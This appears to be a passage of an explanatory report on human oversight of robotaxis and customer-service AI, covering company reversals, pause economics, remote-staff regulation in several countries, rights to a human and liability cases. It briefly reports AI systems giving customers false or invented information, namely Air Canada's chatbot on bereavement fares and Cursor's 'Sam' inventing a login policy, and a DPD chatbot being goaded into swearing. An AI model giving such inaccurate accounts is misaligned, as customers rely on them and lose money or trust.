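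Sometimes a company shuts down a service after a member of the public exposes a fault. In January 2024, a customer of the British parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. His posts about it spread widely, and DPD switched off the AI part of its chat. The company blamed a system update from the day before. A few test conversations after the update might have revealed the fault before customers used the chatbot.

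### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna returned work to people more gradually and for a different reason. In February 2024, the payments firm said its AI assistant had done the work of 700 full-time staff in its first month. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring service workers again, beginning with a small trial of remote staff, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

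Klarna never switched its assistant off, although many headlines described the reversal as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. That was more work than the assistant did before the reversal, though Klarna's business had also grown. Klarna's own figures measure how much work the assistant did, not how many customers had their problems solved.

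Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely. It announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. The bank apologized in August and let the workers keep their jobs.

Klarna's figure of 853 is also a rough measure of how hard its assistant would be to stop. If the company had to take it offline tomorrow, it would need that many extra trained full-time workers to give customers the same service. Klarna should know which subjects its existing staff could take over and in what order, but it doesn't need to employ all the extra workers as a precaution.

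### Pausing too early or too late

A company can compare the cost of pausing service unnecessarily with the cost of failing to pause. Suppose a day without robotaxis costs the company and its riders $500,000, while operating through a serious flood costs $5 million on average, including blocked streets, ruined cars and a small chance that somebody dies. A day's pause is then worthwhile if the chance of such a flood is above 10%.

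In this example, a four-day pause costs $2 million. A company that can get its fleet off the road within half an hour could instead wait for each storm and stop for six hours on each of the four days, which costs $500,000. Waiting saves $1.5 million, so it is the better choice unless the chance of reacting too late is above 30%. After the morning of November 18, Waymo had reason to think its chance of reacting too late was high.

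A company that pauses service too early loses every fare during the pause, while much of the harm from pausing too late falls on drivers stuck behind its cars and on ambulance crews, who can't charge the company for it. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore tend to stop too late. Bad publicity reduces this tendency somewhat, and a regulator that can close freeways to its cars reduces it more.

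Stopping a single tool early usually costs little for a service AI. Suppose the airline's AI pays 100 refunds an hour, averaging $200, and staff suspect a fault that would make it pay one in ten of them twice. If the fault is real, leaving the tool on would lose $2,000 an hour. Holding the refunds for an hour might cost $100, or $1 each, in extra messages and annoyance, so the airline should hold them if the fault is more than 5% likely. Taking the whole AI offline needs much stronger evidence, because a passenger with a flight in two hours would then have to queue behind passengers with baggage questions.

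## What the law requires and who answers for mistakes

Much of the harm from weak oversight falls on people outside the company, such as other drivers, ambulance crews and customers who got a wrong answer. Lawmakers can hold the company responsible by setting standards for its staff in advance or by making it pay for harm afterward. Companies that run driverless cars now face some rules of both kinds, while most companies that use customer-service AI only have to pay for harm afterward.

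### California's rules for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, which it calls the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services.

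| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License | Any valid driver's license | Held for three years, with at most one violation point |
| State permit | No | Yes |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of task |
| Fatigue | No rule | The company must assess and reduce the risk |
| Able to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |
| Staff per vehicle | No minimum | No minimum |
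| Location | Anywhere | Anywhere until July 2028, then the United States |

According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts as valid, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines qualify. The lack of a fatigue rule for remote assistants is harder to defend, because a tired assistant can misread a school bus's stop arm as easily as a tired driver can. People who drive heavy trucks remotely must also follow truckers' limit of 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour window. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts but only give advice, so that limit wouldn't apply to them.

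Much therefore depends on who counts as a driver. The California DMV took its definitions from J3016 after the industry objected to an earlier draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Tesla's staff are clearly remote drivers when they steer. Waymo's unused tool for moving a car at 2 mph is harder to classify, because the employee commands the movement but the steering stays fixed.

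The DMV sets no minimum number of assistants and no maximum delay. A company must explain how it sets staffing levels, report its average and longest delays, and describe how it tested that its operations can handle them. This lets a company with better software employ fewer people, but the DMV has to recognize a bad plan in advance. Waymo's staffing before the San Francisco power cut would probably have looked adequate in a plan, since it worked on ordinary days.

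The rules for emergencies are more exact. Since July 1, 2026, a company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the vehicle is doing. A 2024 law had already set this requirement, but it was not yet in force when emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold during the power cut.

Senate Bill 1246, signed on September 30, 2026, adds further requirements starting in July 2028. An early version required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and an amendment described in a legislative committee's analysis loosened that to one for every five. For 1,000 cars on the road, those ratios would have required about 333 and 200 workers, compared with 23 at the ratio Waymo reported in February.

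The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has no ratio. Instead, a company must have enough staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or an official requests their support, unless the mobile network fails for reasons beyond the company's control. This is a better rule because the harm from blocking an ambulance depends on how long the car waits for help. It is also demanding, since a power cut would not excuse a slow response if the network were still running. Waymo would need either more staff for such days or cars that send fewer requests.

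The law also requires companies to send a technician immediately when a car crashes or an emergency official asks for one. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Sen. Dave Cortese's office, describes a driverless car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. Under the new law, a company can face a penalty if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

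### What companies have to report

Two California agencies count stopped robotaxis differently. The utilities commission counts every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help. The DMV counts only "immobilizations", in which a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. Waymo had 1,593 stops during the power cut by the commission's measure, but about 60 at most would have met the DMV's definition, because in the others the cars drove on by themselves.

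The DMV's reports contain more detail about each case, including how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and what staff tried first. Companies must also send collision reports to the commission and NHTSA within a day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

A wrong answer from a remote assistant fits none of these categories unless it leads to a collision or a stuck car. If the Austin school-bus error had happened in California, the state would probably have learned of it only if a police officer had seen it. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" for a driverless car's traffic violation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must respond within 72 hours. The notice carries no set fine, and the California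 Assembly Transportation Committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notices.

Before April, the DMV could enforce its rules only by suspending or revoking a permit. It can now also limit the size of a company's fleet and the hours, roads or weather in which it operates, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

A company can pay more for lying in a report than for the violation itself. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report about the San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The report left out that Cruise's car had dragged the woman.

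The utilities commission may change some of its rules soon. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision dated September 4, 2026, covers permits, exemptions and airports and leaves rules on remote staff to the DMV. It has no legal effect unless the commission approves it, which could happen on October 8 at the earliest.

### Germany, Britain and China

Since July 2021, German law has called the person who oversees a self-driving vehicle remotely the "technical supervisor". The supervisor can approve maneuvers the vehicle proposes, must be able to switch it off, and must contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driver's license. They don't have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the law sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors. A separate ordinance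 has allowed remote driving since December 2025, as a five-year trial.

Two of Germany's requirements fill gaps in California's. The vehicle must record when a supervisor approves a maneuver, so investigators can count the approvals. It must also check the maneuver and refuse to perform it if it would endanger anyone. American companies say their vehicles also refuse dangerous maneuvers, but Germany requires this before it approves a vehicle.

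Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its effect still depends on secondary rules. The Act requires trips with nobody responsible on board to have a licensed operator that can detect and respond to problems during the journey. The secondary rules will determine what staffing and training this requires. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information from the authorities.

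China's national trial guidelines of December 2023 required one remote worker for every three driverless taxis, a rule regulators have since relaxed. Inspectors can easily check a ratio, but it does not reflect how often the cars need help.

### The dispute over American federal standards

No American federal rule sets who may assist a driverless car, where they may work or how many of them a company needs. Several bills would change part of this:

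| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Require remote staff for driverless trucks to be in the US or its territories | A House committee approved it on May 22, 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Set federal safety standards and override state laws | A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 on February 10, 2026 |
| AV Safety Data Act | Make companies report miles, unplanned stops and injuries | Introduced in the House in July 2025 and the Senate in January 2026 |
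| Senator Markey's planned bill | Set rules on remote staff's location, delays, qualifications and reporting | Announced on March 31, 2026 |

The trucking bill's location rule covers assistants and dispatchers as well as remote drivers, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The rule would change little for Aurora, whose staff are already in Texas and Pennsylvania. The bill would also override state laws that require a human driver in the truck, according to Rep. Fong's office's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether Congress would agree on wider legislation before its term ended.

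Industry and its critics both want a federal law, but they disagree over the SELF DRIVE Act. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo supports the bill and unions oppose it. A single federal standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state. Critics fear that it would remove state rules without putting much in their place. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that a January draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the February version, though she expects an eventual agreement.

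The companies' best argument is that their systems change faster than the law. A rule written around today's requests could force companies to keep staff for problems the software has since learned to solve. Reason Foundation makes a similar case for rules that specify results instead of methods. Waymo told the utilities commission in January that the power cut raised no safety issue needing new rules, because the company had already found ways to prevent a repeat. It released the number of stops "voluntarily" and maintained that such data are confidential.

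That response is only partly convincing. Waymo fixed the problem with dark signals quickly, but only after the streets were blocked, and its fixes for construction zones failed. Flexibility is also a weak argument for secrecy, because a company can change its staffing often and still report how often its assistants are wrong.

Sen. Edward Markey's main complaint is about disclosure, and the evidence supports him. Figures on how often staff intervene are missing, and his office (2026) reports that each company seems to decide for itself how much delay is safe. Regulators could meet Waymo's objection to raw counts of requests by defining a better measure, such as wrong answers per 10,000 requests of each type, which would reveal very little about how the software works.

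The case against overseas staff is weaker. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican from Georgia, asked the Department of Transportation in February to investigate them, warning that they may not know American road signs and won't face the consequences of reckless decisions. In his letter (Rep. Buddy Carter's office, 2026), he also suggests that they might directly control cars, which Waymo's assistants can't do. His point about consequences has some merit, since prosecuting someone in another country is difficult. But the clearest known error came from Michigan, and a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented it.

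### When EU law requires oversight of a service AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The company using the system must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only "high-risk" uses, which don't include ordinary customer service. A bank's AI that explains card fees doesn't have to comply, but one that decides whether a customer is creditworthy does. The high-risk list also includes pricing life or health insurance and recognizing emotions from biometric data. An airline's software could therefore be high-risk if it detects anger in a caller's voice, but not if it detects anger in a typed message or refuses a refund. Driverless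 cars are mostly outside the Act's direct requirements because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-approval laws.

The article was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay it until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A simpler duty does apply to customer service. Since August 2, 2026, an AI that deals directly with people in the EU must be designed so that they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. Cursor's "Sam" would now need a label there. With one, customers would have known that an AI wrote the email, but not that the login policy in it was invented.

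### The right to reach a person

Other laws give some customers a right to a human, usually in particular industries:

| Rule | Status | Who can ask for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Applies since May 2018 | Someone affected by a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects |
| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | Applies since June 19, 2026 | A consumer using a firm's online tools, before signing a contract and in justified cases afterward |
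| Spain's customer-service law | In force since December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt | Customers of large companies and of basic services such as energy, phones and transport |
| US FAA Reauthorization Act | Signed in May 2024 | Passengers of larger airlines, at any hour |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | US Senate bill, introduced in July 2025 | Callers, who could ask for someone in the United States |

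The GDPR right is the broadest but rarely helps with an ordinary complaint. It covers decisions as serious as refusing someone a loan, but almost certainly not refusing to refund a $120 seat fee. Where the right applies, the person reviewing the decision must have the authority to change it. An employee who just approves whatever the AI proposed wouldn't be enough.

The directive on financial services is more practical because the customer doesn't have to show that a decision has harmed them. Someone choosing a loan or an insurance policy through a chatbot can ask for a person before signing. After signing, they can do so only in "justified" cases, and the directive leaves room for argument about which cases those are.

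A right to speak to a person means little without a limit on the wait, since an airline could otherwise comply with a nine-hour queue. Spain's law therefore requires companies to answer 95% of calls asking for personal service in three minutes on average. If inspectors measure this over a year, an airline with a million such calls could keep 50,000 people waiting longer and still comply, far more than the 2,700 in the example of the canceled flights. The rule should work well against everyday understaffing but help much less during storms.

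The U.S. airline law requires large airlines to provide free access to a live agent around the clock, so they can't leave a passenger who asks for a person overnight with only the AI. But the law doesn't guarantee that the agent can waive a fee.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Even when no special right applies, customers can hold a company to what its AI told them. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, decided the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, on February 14, 2024.

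After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

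Moffatt won because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed him a duty of care, it carelessly gave him wrong information, and he lost money by reasonably relying on that information. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

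Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, and the chatbot was older than today's service AI. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the software works, and customers have more reason to rely on a newer AI that can answer more questions. A general warning that the AI may make mistakes might weaken a customer's claim, but probably not by much if the company offers the AI as its main way of answering questions.

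The ruling applies only when the customer relied on the answer. The passenger to whom the AI promised "the full amount back," although $120 of her $400 was for a seat she had chosen, would struggle to win on the same grounds as Moffatt. She had already spent the money, so the promise didn't cause the loss. A passenger who cancels a ticket because the AI wrongly told him cancellation was free has a much better claim. An airline deciding which replies a person or a second program should check could start with those that customers are about to act on.

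### When a remote assistant misleads a car

If the Waymo had hit a child crossing in front of the Austin school bus, the child's family could have sued the company on several grounds under American state law. Employers are generally liable for mistakes employees make while doing their jobs, so Waymo could be liable for the assistant's wrong "No". The family could also argue that Waymo was negligent in how it worded the question or trained the assistant, or that the car's design was defective because it let the assistant's answer outweigh the car's own evidence.

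All of these lead to the company, so the family may not need to prove exactly who or what failed. If the assistant works for a contractor, the case gets more complicated because the two firms may blame each other. California reduces the risk that nobody pays by requiring a manufacturer to show that it can cover up to $5 million in judgments for deaths, injuries and damage.

In some countries, crash victims can be paid before anyone decides who was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault and must have insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. Under a 2018 law in Britain, the insurer pays the victim when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt new product-liability rules that treat software as a product.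 These rules cover injury and damaged property, so they could help the family of a child hit by a car but not an airline passenger like Moffatt, who had only lost money.

Criminal blame can fall on the person overseeing the system rather than the company. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation, although the NTSB had also found fault with Uber's supervision. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

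A remote assistant has a better defense than that driver had. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over, whereas an assistant answers one question in a few seconds and can't steer. A company that has told regulators its car is always in charge of the driving would also find it awkward to argue later that the assistant was in charge.
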